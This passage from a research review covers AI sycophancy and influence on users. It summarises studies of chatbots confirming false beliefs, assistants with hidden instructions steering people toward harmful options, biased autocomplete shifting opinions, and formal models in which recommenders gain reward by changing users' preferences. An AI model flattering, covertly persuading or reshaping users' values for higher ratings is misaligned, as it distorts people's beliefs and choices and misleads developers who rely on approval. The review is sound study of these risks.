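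OpenAI's update is better evidence than a simulation that the problem can reach real users, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and says only that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It hasn't shown what the update would have done without the ratings.

### Harmful influence in real conversations, and how users rated it

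Researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group looked for harmful influence in ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude by studying 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

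A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

| Potential | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | The user trusts only its ethical guidance |
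| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values | The user does this across many areas of life |

Reality distortion potential was the most common severe type, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two severe types occurred in more than one in 10,000. At the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

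The chatbot rarely invented the false belief. Most often, the user asked for confirmation, the chatbot gave it emphatically, and the user built on that answer. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, there were signs that they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people may never return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

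A version of Claude did the classifying. Its ratings were within one severity level of a human rater's in over 95% of the cases the researchers checked, but that is a lenient standard when the scale has only four levels, from "none" to "severe". The percentages are best read as rough estimates.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, as did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when the user seemed to have acted or made a judgment against their own values.

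The last result partly follows from the method, because such cases were often identified by the user's expressions of regret. The result for false beliefs is more troubling, because someone who has come to believe something false doesn't know they are mistaken, so the developer can't detect the problem from their approval.

These ratings don't show that the distortion itself pleased people. Only some users rate conversations, their ratings covered the whole exchange, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also tested a preference model, which is a program trained to predict which answers people prefer and used as a reward in training. They had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then kept the reply that the preference model scored highest. This didn't change the share of disempowering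 replies much. The preference model was designed to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the effect of rewarding approval alone.

### What agreement does to a user's judgement

Experiments can compare answers directly because the researchers decide who gets which. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat.

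| Effect of the agreeing reply, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make repairs | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply as good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

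All these differences were statistically significant. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply. People trusted the supposed human more, but an agreeing reply influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. Participants often described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair.

The comparison may overstate the effect of agreement. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. There was no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from people who lost confidence when a machine told them they were wrong. The disagreeing chatbot may also have been mistaken sometimes, since it took this view whatever the person had done, so a lower rating could reflect an unfair judgement rather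 than the user's vanity.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. In a separate three-week trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than users of a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one. These outcomes aren't identical to those Cheng and colleagues measured, but the results suggest that much of the earlier effect depended on comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one.

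The finding that people want to return to sycophantic chatbots is better supported. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

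People may object to bluntness more than they reward extra flattery. In the user studies for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective assistant 3.66 for respect on average and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. But an ordinary assistant scored about as well as the sycophantic ones on respect, satisfaction and trust. If that is typical, developers who want users' approval have little reason to make an ordinary chatbot more flattering, and some reason not to make it more candid.

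### Whether users are the best judges

There is a good case for relying on users' approval, because users know their own circumstances and aims, and a developer who overrules them may be imposing other values. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day and gets it is right that the chatbot helped. Sharma and colleagues themselves argue that an AI which substitutes its own values for the user's is disempowering, even when the substitution is well meant, and they accept that some people may really want to defer.

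Training a chatbot on its users' approval works best when users can see what the chatbot did, know how it turned out, and judge by standards that the conversation hasn't changed. The booking example fails the first condition, and advice about a quarrel usually fails the second. Developers could address the first problem by showing users the error, and the second by asking them to rate the advice again a week later.

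Waiting doesn't help with the third condition. If a chatbot has convinced someone that their sister is cruel, they may sincerely approve of its advice a week later, and approve even more if they have stopped speaking to her. Most of the Claude users who acted on distorted beliefs expressed continued belief, not regret. Their approval is partly a product of the influence it is supposed to evaluate. (In formal terms, such training optimises for the judgement a person ends up with, whatever produced it.)

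A developer therefore needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the judgement the chatbot has influenced. It could ask people beforehand what kind of help they want, such as support or a second opinion, and check the chatbot's answers against what they said. Independent reviewers could also read the conversations. Reviewers have their own biases, but the chatbot usually knows nothing about the person reviewing. Williams and colleagues note that this makes it harder to tailor an answer to a reviewer's weaknesses than to a user's.

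### What developers have changed

According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback still plays a central part in training, but companies now often add artificial examples generated from a written description of how the model should behave. The description can include a rule against confirming a delusion, even when the user would love the model to do so. But training on users' approval can work against such a rule. OpenAI already had a document that discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o episode happened.

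After that episode, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to try some models with volunteers first. These commitments address the mistake OpenAI made in April 2025, when it let favourable ratings outweigh its testers' doubts. Williams and colleagues' results suggest that the tests would also need to use conversations like those in training, including some with vulnerable users, because general tests missed behaviour that the models in their study showed to only a few users.

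OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. Long-term ratings should reveal advice that people come to regret, but not beliefs they never question. Control over personality may help less, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives.

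## How conversations with chatbots changed people's preferences in trials

Real people can want something different after a conversation, unlike the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Several trials have randomly assigned people to different AI partners and then asked them what they would choose or believe.

### Five minutes with a human or an AI listener

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot about one's feelings makes people want to do it again. In two experiments, people recalled an emotional event from the past month and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of these choices, and told people whether their partner was an AI or a human. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI (GPT-4o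 in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other) and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

Afterwards, 70.1% of people who had talked to the AI said they would rather talk to an AI than a human stranger the next time something emotional happened, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference was significant both among people who had originally wanted the AI and among those who had wanted a human.

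This looks as if the AI drew people in, but the group sizes in the paper suggest a different explanation.

| Assigned partner | People | Chose the AI before talking | Would choose the AI next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Overall, the preferences of people who talked to the AI hardly changed. Some who had wanted a human switched to the AI, but nearly as many must have switched the other way. Most of the gap between the two groups comes from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again. The comparison over time is rough, because the first question was about a fellow participant and the second about a stranger. The experiments also had no group that talked to nobody, so they can't show how much either conversation itself changed people's preferences.

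People's beliefs about their listeners also changed. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the AI rated it 1.07 points higher for emotional support than they had expected (0.91 standard deviations), and 0.52 points higher for not judging them. Those who talked to a human found their listener 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected, but no more supportive. People who had wanted a human were disappointed by the support they got. The human listeners may have been a weak comparison. They were other paid participants, who probably did worse than a friend would have, and they wrote about 15 words per message while the AI wrote about 57.

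### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. The 981 people in the analysis talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of subject. On the first and last days, participants marked whether they would choose a chatbot, a human or both for "venting/talking about personal issues".

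| Daily conversations | Would choose a chatbot: first → last day | Would choose a human: first → last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for people's first answers, the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end were about three times as high in the personal-topic group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the free-choice group. Only the personal-topic group had a significantly larger fall in choosing a human than the non-personal group.

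Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences changed only when conversations became personal. The topic clearly mattered, but the free-choice group's results make that conclusion less certain. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group and under 10% in the free-choice group, yet interest in chatbots rose by nearly the same amount in both. Perhaps a few personal conversations are enough, or perhaps they have more effect when people choose to start them.

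People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end of the trial. Training on users' approval tends to reward validation, so it would be useful to know whether validation causes this shift. The trial can't show that, because the amount of validation wasn't randomized. People who are coming to like a chatbot may confide in it more, which gives it more feelings to validate.

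Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the comparison shows the effect of the conversation topic. The non-personal group's results suggest that a month of ordinary life and a repeated survey don't by themselves raise interest in confiding in a chatbot. But this group isn't a true baseline, because a month of impersonal questions may have taught people to think of the chatbot as a tool and kept their interest in confiding lower than it would otherwise have been. A parent deciding whether a lonely teenager should have a chatbot at all would want a comparison with people who didn't use one.

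Many people also dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the trial analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people it enrolled. Among those analysed, the personal group was already 11 points more willing to choose a chatbot than the non-personal group on the first day, a gap that chance would rarely produce between groups of this size. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the personal group. If so, the results describe people who were willing to continue.

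### Learning about a partner or wanting something different

Someone who switches from a human to an AI listener may have learned something about the AI, or may now want different things from a listener. As an invented example, suppose a person cares about two things in a listener: support and not being judged. They score each listener by multiplying how much they care about each quality by how much of it they expect, then adding the results. Their expectations of the human stay at 6 for support and 4 for not judging.

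| | Weight on support / not being judged | Expected from AI: support / not judging | AI's score | Human's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 0.6 / 0.4 | 4 / 6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | Human |
| Has learned that the AI is more supportive | 0.6 / 0.4 | 5 / 6 | 5.4 | 5.2 | AI |
| Now cares more about not being judged | 0.4 / 0.6 | 4 / 6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | AI |

The person's beliefs have changed in the second row, and their preferences have changed in the third. A company that records only choices would see the same switch in both cases.

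The five-minute experiments fit the learning explanation fairly well. Before the conversation, people's beliefs about emotional support were the best predictor of whom they chose, and these beliefs then rose by about a point among people who talked to the AI. After the conversation, people who had wanted a human but got the AI expected as much support from it as those who had chosen the AI had expected beforehand. But Shi and colleagues asked how important each quality was only before the conversation, so they can't rule out that people also came to weigh the qualities differently. For the 28-day trial, they report choices but not beliefs about support.

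The simplest improvement would be to ask about importance again afterwards. Researchers could also have another group read other people's conversations with the AI until their beliefs about it had improved by the same amount. If this group chose the AI as often as people who had talked to it, learning would be enough to explain the shift. A third option would be to ask people, before and after a month of use, to choose between an AI and a human they expected to be equally supportive, discreet and non-judgemental. Beliefs about those qualities could then hardly explain a growing preference for the AI, though it could still come from habit or from people discovering a taste they already had.

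Learning can also be harmful. Five minutes with a chatbot gives a person decent evidence of how another five minutes will feel, but little evidence of how relying on one for a year would affect their friendships.

### Autocomplete that moved writers' opinions

Unlike the listener experiments, experiments on writing assistants have included a comparison group that got the information without the interaction. The writing-assistant experiments measured opinions on public issues, which mix factual beliefs with values.

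In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, with hidden instructions to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

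Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with it thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Participants' posts favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues take this as a sign that good arguments weren't the main cause, because arguments should persuade people gradually. But a five-sentence post leaves little room for gradual change.

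*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others, including several of the same researchers. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some used an assistant that favoured the tests, some wrote alone, and others first read a list of the assistant's arguments. People who used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its view on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone probably don't explain the shift, although people may have read the list less carefully.

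Writing itself may change opinions, because people infer their views from what they have written or adjust their views to match it. But the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. The researchers showed 19 writers replays of their own sessions and analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they thought, so they reacted to the assistant's ideas instead of finding their own. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the final text, even after the researchers accounted for words writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control, because they could edit anything.

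In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about one of four issues, such as the death penalty. The views of those who wrote with an AI assistant moved towards the assistant's, while the views of those who wrote alone didn't. The researchers warned some people beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others right afterwards. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three-quarters of people with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

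A general warning may fail because it doesn't identify which of a writer's thoughts came from the assistant. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so he can at least see where an idea started.

### Agents with a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4o to steer people toward a target, whereas the biased assistants had no instructions to persuade anyone. The 233 participants imagined themselves in three situations that involved either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated each option out of 10, discussed the options with an AI for at least ten turns and then rated them again.

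A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent was told in hidden instructions that it would earn 100 points for steering the person to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third agent had the same target and a list of psychological tactics. All three knew the participant's personality traits.

In the emotional situations, 42.3% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option with the manipulative agent, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. The tactics made little difference to this rate, which was 41.5% with the third agent. For purchases, the manipulative agent's rate was just over 60%, well above the neutral agent's, which the paper gives as 35.8% in one place and 28.3% in another. These rates also count people who moved from one harmful option to another, so they don't show how many people the agents talked out of a good choice.

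Most people found the manipulative agents helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of those with the manipulative agent and 29% of those with the tactical one mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. In the emotional scenarios, under 10% did. So for purchases, the tactics made the agent's motive easier to spot. They didn't raise the share of harmful shifts, but the tactical agent had a larger effect on how people rated the good option and the option it was pushing.

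Sabour and colleagues describe the results as changes in preference, but in the purchase scenarios people probably misjudged which product met their needs. The scenario fixed the buyer's budget and requirements, and one of the harmful products cost too much, so coming to favour it didn't mean that someone now wanted to overspend. The emotional scenarios are harder to classify, because a person persuaded to avoid a friend after a quarrel may come to believe that avoidance works or may stop caring about making up. Participants had no real money or friendships at stake, so they may also have given in more easily than they would in real life.

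### Personalised advice that didn't improve the adviser's ratings

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found in *Annie, Are You Okay?* that an AI can change people's minds without improving their opinion of it. They asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Participants saw real data but not the companies' names, and no ranking was clearly right. Each person then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. After the discussion, participants ranked the companies again.

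For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their job, age, income and values. The facts, recommendation and order of arguments stayed the same. With this personalisation, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and their rankings moved further towards the AI's. Matching the AI's style of speech to the person's personality had no reliable effect.

Personalising the arguments did not detectably change seven ratings of the AI, including its trustworthiness, its intelligence and whether its ranking was right. People who saw personalised arguments felt more influenced (5.20 compared with 4.46 on a seven-point scale), but they still changed their preferences. A company that checked only whether users trusted and liked its adviser would have missed the effect.

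The personal details made a ranking feel more fitting without making it any more likely to fit. The researchers assigned the AI's rankings in rotation, without regard to the person, so the AI could use the same life story to argue for any of the six possible orders. This personalisation therefore can't be defended as showing people how an investment fits their lives. People also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, but personalisation had no detectable effect on how those ratings changed. It may be easier to change how people rank three similar companies than to make them want to invest in one.

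### Size, duration and awareness

| Trial | Time with the AI | Main difference | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, listeners | 5 minutes | 70.1% would choose AI next time, against 45.5% after a human listener | Knew whether their partner was an AI |
| Shi and colleagues, with OpenAI | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Choosing a chatbot: up 11.6 points with personal topics, down 1.2 with non-personal ones | Knew they were using ChatGPT |
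| Jakesch and colleagues | One short post | Opinions moved 0.19–0.22 standard deviations | 10–30% saw a slant |
| Williams-Ceci's first experiment, as Dolan reports it | One short essay | Almost half a point out of five | Most saw no bias |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | At least 10 turns per problem | 42.3% shifted towards harm, against 12.8% | Under 10% mentioned a hidden motive |
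| Rahman and colleagues | Up to 10 minutes | 59.2% changed their ranking, against 35.0% | Felt more influenced |

Cohen's h puts differences between percentages on a common scale, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. It is about 0.5 for the listener experiments and the investment advice, and 0.68 for the emotional problems. Each trial compared its AI with something different (a human stranger, a less personal adviser or an honest agent), so we can't use these numbers to rank the kinds of AI by how much they influence people.

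Only the trial with OpenAI measured the change beyond a single session, and its participants were still using ChatGPT every day when they answered the last question. None of the trials shows whether a new preference lasts after the conversations stop. In the experiment on X's feed, the algorithm's effect persisted after it was turned off because people had followed new accounts while it was on. Something similar could happen to a person who confides in a chatbot long enough to lose touch with friends, since the chatbot might then be the best listener they have left.

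## Whose preferences should count when preferences change

Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot for comfort may be glad of it, even if they would have been dismayed beforehand to learn how far they would drift from their friends. A developer who wants to serve this person has to decide which judgement to follow. Carroll and colleagues give a smaller example in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier instruction and her current one. If it soothed her worries about her health in the meantime, it also helped to change her preference.

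Carroll and colleagues added preference change to the mathematics that developers use to define a good decision. They compared eight rules for whose preferences a system should serve and found that each rule fails in at least one case.

### Putting a changing person into the decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations S, the possible actions A, a rule T that gives the chance of each next situation, and a reward function R that scores every step. The best policy has the highest expected total score. R represents a person's preferences and stays the same throughout, so the model can't account for changes in those preferences.

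A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of states of mind that the person could be in:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Each state of mind θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) now gives the joint probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, so an action can change both the world and the person who judges it. The person in any state of mind can score any step, including steps that occur when they are in a different one. For example, Alice on the first day has a view about what the assistant should do when she later asks for fast food.

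A policy is best according to θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ. Sometimes one policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach, and then it doesn't matter whose preferences count. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if there is no such policy. In symbols, no π satisfies

π ∈ arg max E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] for every θ in Θ.

Carroll and colleagues argue that treating a person's state of mind as one more part of the situation, and keeping a single reward function, only hides the choice of whose preferences count. The obvious way to do this is to score each step by the person's preferences at that moment, which is one of the eight rules and has serious problems.

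A developer would also need to know whether someone's preferences had changed at all. The scores in a DR-MDP come from asking or observing people, so hunger or a careless answer can look like a new preference. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates "legitimate" changes in people's moral judgements, which an AI should follow, from changes it might ignore. It suggests reweighting people's answers when the change is legitimate and using training methods that tolerate random variation when the answers are merely unstable. But the developer would still have to work out which of the two explains a set of inconsistent answers.

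### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which turns him back. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

| | Leaves Bob alone | Shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

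Bob currently never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but if he became one, he would always want to see it. No policy satisfies both preferences, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the recommender adds up the scores Bob gives each video when he watches it. The first conspiracy video scores −100 because Bob still has his present preferences when he judges it, and every later one scores 100.

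| Number of steps | Always shows conspiracy theories | Always leaves Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone only over more than two steps, and each further step increases the difference by 90 points. A recommender with a horizon of three or more steps would therefore immediately turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

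If the present Bob minds so much, he could perhaps give a lower score. With −1,000 instead of −100, influence would be worthwhile only from the thirteenth step. But the other Bob could respond by raising his own score, and the present Bob would then have to go lower still. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, in which people exaggerate to get their way, and see no natural stopping point.

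The same numbers also fit a case in which many people would want the influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even on days when she is tired. If her scores match Bob's, a rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so it either leaves Diana on the couch or turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. To treat them differently, a designer needs other facts, such as whether the videos are true or whether Diana hired the trainer for this purpose.

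### The reluctant poet

Serving the preferences a person starts with doesn't always work, though it may seem safer because the system then gains nothing by changing them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

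An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he scores every day of it at −10 by his later preferences. The change in what he wants is a side effect of giving him the life he used to want. The assistant would do the same if he came to hate poetry even more, so serving someone's initial preferences can make them miserable by their later ones, with no limit on how miserable.

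### Eight objectives

In the table below, rₜ(θ) is the score that the person in state of mind θ gives to step t, and each sum is over all steps. The person's state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t, and θ_H at the end. "Without the system" means under the inaction policy, π₀.

| Objective | What it maximises | Why it seems right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Favours changing people into versions that give higher scores |
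| Final reward | Σ rₜ(θ_H) | People often judge best in hindsight | Ignores every earlier version, so it favours influencing Bob even over one step |
| Initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Later preferences don't count, so there seems to be no reason to change them | Can lock in old preferences, or push Derek into a life he will hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ rₜ(θ), averaged over the θ likely at step t without the system | People can change as they would have anyway | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and still pushes Derek |
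| Constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the path of θ as it would have been without the system | Forbids influence, then serves the person at each moment | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) for the current step only | The system can't plan to profit from later preferences | Still serves clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ*) for one chosen θ* | One version of the person may have the right values | Somebody has to choose θ*, and serving it can still push the person away from it |
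| ParetoUD | A policy that every θ likes at least as much as inaction, and that can't be improved for one θ without a loss to another | No version of the person loses | Often permits only inaction |

Developers already use several of these, usually without choosing to. A recommender trained to maximize total clicks over a long horizon comes close to optimizing real-time reward. A chatbot trained on ratings that people give after reading its answers is closer to optimizing final reward. A developer who learns a user's preferences once and then trains a system to satisfy them for a long time is using something like initial reward. These matches are loose because training combines feedback from many people in many moods.

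Real-time reward can even favor influencing a person when every version of him would rather be left alone. Suppose Bob initially gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, but after being influenced he gives them 25 and 20. Both versions of Bob prefer being left alone. Yet three steps without influence total 15 points, while influencing him twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The recommender gets the higher total by turning Bob into someone who scores both options higher. Adding the scores of different versions assumes that a point means the same to each of them, and nobody knows how to check that.

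One compromise is to count several versions of a person at once. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's argument that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves. Applied to Bob's scores over three steps, this rule would leave him alone only if his present self had more than about 65% of the weight, and the same weighting would leave Diana on the couch.

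### Holding people to their old values

Initial reward has a less obvious problem that may matter more in daily life. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves his initial preferences will keep him one. If he loses interest on his own, it will draw him back in. Retraining the system on his latest preferences might not help, because the system may have already kept those preferences from changing.

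Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind modelled how this could affect a population of people with personal assistants. Each person has values V, and their assistant has an estimate M of those values. At every step, the assistant moves M towards V by a fraction λ of the gap between them, while its influence moves V towards M by a fraction α of the same gap. People's values also change as they learn from their circumstances and copy those around them, and they drift at random.

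In an invented example with one person, circumstances change so that values of 1 would suit the person better than their present values of 0. On their own, they would close 10% of the remaining gap at each step and reach 0.65 after ten steps. With an assistant that pulls at α = 0.3 and updates slowly, at λ = 0.05, they would reach only 0.29. If the assistant instead copied their latest values at every step, they would reach 0.55, so even a small delay holds them back.

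People in the model use an assistant more when its picture of their values is more accurate. A person and an assistant can therefore stay well matched while both fall behind a changing world, and the person will have no reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed strength of alignment is a possible failure, and that assistants should adapt. They assume the pull towards past values rather than measuring it. They also assume that each environment has a set of values that suits it best, though they say that resisting society's norms may sometimes be a moral necessity.

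### Three effects of the horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon makes undesirable influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by pointing out that a longer horizon has several effects at once.

It makes more kinds of influence possible. A system can't learn to spend ten steps wearing someone down if its training covers only five.

It also gives influence time to pay for itself, as it does with Bob after the second step. This is why, in their theorem about a person who can change only once, even a slightly higher average reward makes influence the best choice over a long enough horizon. A change that cost 1,000 points and earned an extra half point a step would pay for itself after 2,000 steps. (Bob falls outside the theorem because he recovers when left alone, but the arithmetic is similar.)

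Finally, a longer horizon can reveal harms, such as users losing trust in a recommender that serves clickbait. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could also make other tactics worthwhile for the recommender, such as building a habit that takes weeks to form.

These effects can combine so that influencing the person is the better choice only at intermediate planning horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that, eventually going below zero. Influence has the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested the system at 5 and 20 steps would miss the problem.

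It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube's system chose each video by the watch time it predicted for the whole session. It looked myopic because it picked one video at a time. But if a company keeps retraining such a system on the sessions that the system's choices produce, the predictions come to include the effects of the system's later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session.

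### Requiring every version of the person to agree

A system that never influences anyone would make a poor tutor or therapist. Carroll and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that allows influence without having to say which influence is legitimate. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having no system at all:

E_π[Σ R_θ] ≥ E_π₀[Σ R_θ] for every θ in Θ.

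The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, also requires the system to pick a policy from this set that can't be improved for one version of the person without making another worse off. Without that requirement, the system could always meet the objective by doing nothing, since inaction is never worse than itself.

The rule works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's undecided self and possible future selves as a cook and a teacher disagree about which career is best, but they all think that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the system to persuade Taylor to take up either career. It doesn't determine which one, although the choice will decide who Taylor becomes.

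With Bob and Diana, the rule permits only inaction. Over three steps, the present Bob scores constant conspiracy videos at −300 and being left alone at 30, so he blocks the videos. The tired Diana blocks the nudges by the same margin. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in real life too. They seem to be right, because Θ contains every state of mind the person could reach, however unlikely, and each has a veto. The more ways a system could change someone, the more versions of that person have to agree before it may act. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, developers might ask whether they should build the system at all.

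### Removing the motive for influence

A designer can also try to ensure that a system never benefits from changing people, without deciding which changes are good or bad. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train a system to ignore anything it could gain through its effect on the delicate part.

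To score an action, the designer first estimates how the delicate part would have developed after some default action. The software then calculates the reward as if it had developed that way whatever the system did:

choose a to maximise U(a, Z_default).

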